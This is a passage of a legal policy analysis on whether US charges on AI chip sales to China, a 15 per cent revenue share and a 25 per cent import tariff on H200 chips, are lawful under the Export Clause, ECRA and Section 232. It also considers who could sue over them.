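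The government can also argue that because it may refuse every licence, it may charge for one. The Supreme Court has rejected this reasoning for other constitutional protections. Under its doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government may not make a benefit depend on giving up a constitutional right, even if it has no duty to grant the benefit.

*Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) applied the doctrine to money. A Florida agency refused a landowner a building permit unless he built less or paid for work on public land several miles away. The Court held that such a demand must be closely connected to the harm the building would do and roughly proportionate to it. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger an H20 poses in China.

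*Koontz* was about private property, and judges may hesitate to extend it to national security, where they usually defer to the President and nobody has a right to a licence. But without a similar rule, Congress could easily evade the Export Clause by banning all exports and then selling permission to resume them.

An exporter also cannot sign away the clause's protection, because the clause limits the government's power. The U.S. Supreme Court called it "a restriction on the power of Congress" in a 1901 case that it later quoted in the IBM decision. Nvidia's agreement can still make a lawsuit less likely, and a company that paid without protest might find it harder to get its money back.

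Calling the arrangement a contract does little to justify the charge, because officials can bind the government only to contracts the law authorises them to make, and no law authorises BIS to sell licences. In *Suwannee Steamship Co. v. United States* (1960), a federal court ordered the government to return money a shipowner had paid the Maritime Administration to approve a ship's transfer abroad. The agency could refuse approval, but it had no authority to charge for it.

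A broader defence relies on the President's power over foreign trade, including the wide discretion ECRA gives him over what may leave the country. However, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court refused to treat a power to regulate trade as a power to tax it. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey 2026) reports that the Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law for national emergencies, does not authorise tariffs. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), the Court stressed that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. The President's position is even weaker under ECRA, which expressly bans licence fees.

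### An import duty on chips that enter only to leave

Representative Gregory Meeks described the H200 arrangement as a workaround after hearing Teter's testimony, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). A workaround can be legal, but calling the charge an import duty does not settle whether it is one, because the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in the harbour case its advice that judges "must regard things rather than names".

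The government's argument is that the duty falls due when a chip enters the country, and that the importer owes it even if BIS later refuses the export licence or the Chinese buyer backs out. The government can also cite *Nufarm America's v. United States* (2008), which the Heritage Foundation's *Export Taxation Clause* lists among cases on the subject. A federal appeals court upheld duties on goods that a company had imported temporarily and then sent to Canada. The court treated the duties as import duties that the government had postponed.

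In *Nufarm*, though, importers ordinarily owed the duty on those goods, whereas the chip tariff exempts nearly everything that stays in the United States. If two H200s arrive from Taiwan on the same flight and the first goes to a data centre in Texas, its importer owes nothing. If the second goes to a testing laboratory and then to Shenzhen, its importer owes 25 per cent because the chip will be exported. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Court wrote that the Export Clause covers duties on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation", which describes the duty on the second chip well.

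The comparison would be less damaging to the government if importers also paid the tariff on some chips that stay in the United States. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether they would pay it on any. Importers have to show that an exemption applies, and EY (2026), an accounting firm, advised them to prepare documents proving what the chips are for. An importer with poor records, or a distributor that has not yet found a buyer, might therefore pay the tariff on a chip that stays in the country. A few such cases would help the government a little, but they would look like unintended results of a tariff aimed at exports.

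The government might also argue that a chip that spends a few days in an American laboratory is only passing through, so it is never "exported from" a state. In *Swan & Finch v. United States* (1903), the Court described exporting as removing goods from the mass of things belonging to the country. But the tariff applies only to goods "entered for consumption", the customs term for goods admitted to the American market. It would be awkward for the government to claim that a chip joined the American market under the tariff but not under the Export Clause.

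The usual 99 per cent refund on re-exported goods would have removed most of the problem by cutting a $7,500 charge to $75, but the proclamation rules it out. Denying the refund is probably lawful in itself, because courts treat it as a privilege that the government can withhold, and the government also withheld it under earlier steel tariffs. But those tariffs also applied to steel that stayed in the country. Chips that stay are exempt, so without refunds the charge falls almost entirely on exports.

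There may be another way to avoid the duty, because American customs law lets importers post a bond instead of paying duty on some goods brought in temporarily for testing. The proclamation, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), leaves in force the chapter of the tariff schedule that contains this provision. H200s might not qualify, because the provision excludes goods imported for sale and these chips usually have a buyer. If they did qualify and BIS still insisted that the exporter pay the duty, it would look much more like a licence fee.

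### How far Section 232 reaches

Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. In a 1976 case about licences to import oil, the Supreme Court held that this power includes charging fees. *Learning Resources* left that decision in place. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court contrasted the emergency law with Section 232, which it said does authorise duties. The ruling therefore leaves the H200 tariff in force, and it gave the administration another reason to prefer Section 232 to simply demanding money.

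Section 232's authority for this particular tariff is less clear. The oil fees were meant to reduce imports, but the H200s bound for China enter the United States mainly because BIS requires a US laboratory to test them. The Congressional Research Service suggests that critics might describe the administration as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", when the law allows it to impose tariffs to adjust imports.

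The tariff also fits badly with the danger meant to justify it. According to the proclamation, the Commerce Secretary found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs and relies too heavily on foreign suppliers. An H200 imported only to pass through a laboratory on its way to China does not add to that reliance, while chips that do, such as those for American data centres, are exempt. The timing is also awkward, because Trump announced the 25 per cent charge on 8 December 2025, two weeks before the Secretary sent him the report recommending it.

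The administration argues in the Federal Register that the tariff will encourage companies to make chips in the United States. A chip made there and sent to China would avoid the duty, but few companies would build a factory to avoid a tariff on a chip that is already a generation old. The proclamation's better argument is that the tariff is the first phase of a plan that includes trade negotiations and, later, much broader duties on chips. Judges might accept a small, oddly designed tariff as part of a larger plan to bring chipmaking back to the United States.

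Courts have traditionally given the President considerable freedom under Section 232. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* may reduce that freedom, because it told judges to interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to the officials who apply them.

ECRA's fee ban may also apply to the tariff, though a judge could reasonably decide either way. The ban's wording does not limit it to fees that BIS collects or that ECRA authorises. The tariff and the new licensing policy took effect on the same day, for the same chips, and Huang called the charge a licensing fee. But the BIS rule does not mention the 25 per cent charge, and the importer owes the duty even if another company applies for the licence.

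### Who could sue

To bring a case in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can put right. The obvious plaintiff is a company that has paid the charge. An importer of H200s could pay and then sue for a refund in the Court of International Trade, a federal court for customs disputes, as the United States Shoe Corporation did. It would generally have two years to sue.

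Exporters have sued over much smaller charges. When the U.S. Supreme Court decided the shoe company's case, about 4,000 other cases over the same harbour tax were waiting in the trade court. Unlike companies selling advanced AI chips to China, those exporters did not need the government's permission for their next shipment.

Chipmakers have something to lose by suing. If Nvidia got the tariff overturned, the government could refuse its next licence, and Nvidia would have trouble challenging the refusal because ECRA exempts licensing decisions from most ordinary judicial review. On the assumptions used earlier, Nvidia keeps at least $15,000 of gross profit on each H200 after paying the charge, which is a good reason not to endanger the licence. It has no H20 payments to recover, because it never made any. AMD would have a claim only if it had paid.

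Nvidia's decision to stop shipping H200s in November 2026 weakens this deterrent, since the company now has fewer sales to China to lose. But it still wants the government's goodwill on licences for Malaysia and Singapore, and perhaps one day for Blackwell sales. It also cannot easily wait for a friendlier president, because the two-year limit on claims for duties paid in 2026 expires in 2028, before the next president takes office in January 2029.

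Other possible plaintiffs have weaker claims.

- **Shareholders.** Two Nvidia stockholders sued the company in Delaware on 14 January 2026, according to Montgomery (2026), in *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*. They argued that ECRA forbids the payments, but they asked only for company records. An Intel investor went further in March, suing the company's chief executive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department over the sale of a 10 per cent stake to the government, as Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm's Sale of 10% to US* (2026) reports. An Nvidia investor who tried the same would have to explain how a deal that brought in billions of dollars of sales harmed the company.
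- **States.** Morales, writing for Tom's Hardware in August 2025, thought that state attorneys general might challenge the 15 per cent deal. Several states did help to defeat the emergency tariffs, which raised the price of things they bought. A state would struggle to show a similar loss here, because the proclamation exempts chips for the public sector.
- **Members of Congress.** The Supreme Court has generally not let individual members sue just because the executive ignored a law.
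- **Opponents of the sales.** Their complaint is that the chips reach China, and ending the charge would not stop that.

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service described only one lawsuit over the charges, the Delaware case, and press accounts of the December testimony mention no ruling since. The administration does not seem to have published a legal opinion on the 15 per cent share. On 7 December Bardella, a former adviser to the House Oversight Committee, was still urging Congress to demand the legal analysis behind it. After Huang resigned in November, the senior Democrats on the two tax-writing committees began investigating the administration's dealings with Nvidia, according to Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings*.

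### How the two charges compare

The table gives a rough judgement of each objection's strength. As far as the public record shows, no court has tested any of these objections against either charge.

| Objection | 15 per cent share (H20, MI308) | 25 per cent tariff (H200, MI325X) |
|---|---|---|
| The Constitution forbids taxes on exports | Strong for chips shipped from the United States, weak for chips shipped directly from Taiwan | Fairly strong, because nearly all the chips that stay are exempt |
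| ECRA forbids licence fees | Strong | Moderate, because customs collects the money as an import duty |
| No law authorises the charge | Very strong | Moderate, because Section 232 allows duties but perhaps not this one |

The 15 per cent share was easier to refuse than the tariff, and Nvidia refused it without going to court. The tariff has a much better legal basis, but bringing the chips through the United States exposed the administration to a constitutional objection it could have avoided by leaving them in Taiwan.

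Congress could repair the statutory defects by amending ECRA to allow a revenue share, or by amending Section 232 to cover chips that enter only for testing. But it could not authorise a tax on exports. If Congress wanted the government to take a share of chip sales to China, the safest design would be an openly authorised charge on chips that go straight from Taiwan to the customer. That would mean giving up the laboratory tests in the United States, or having an American laboratory do them in Taiwan.
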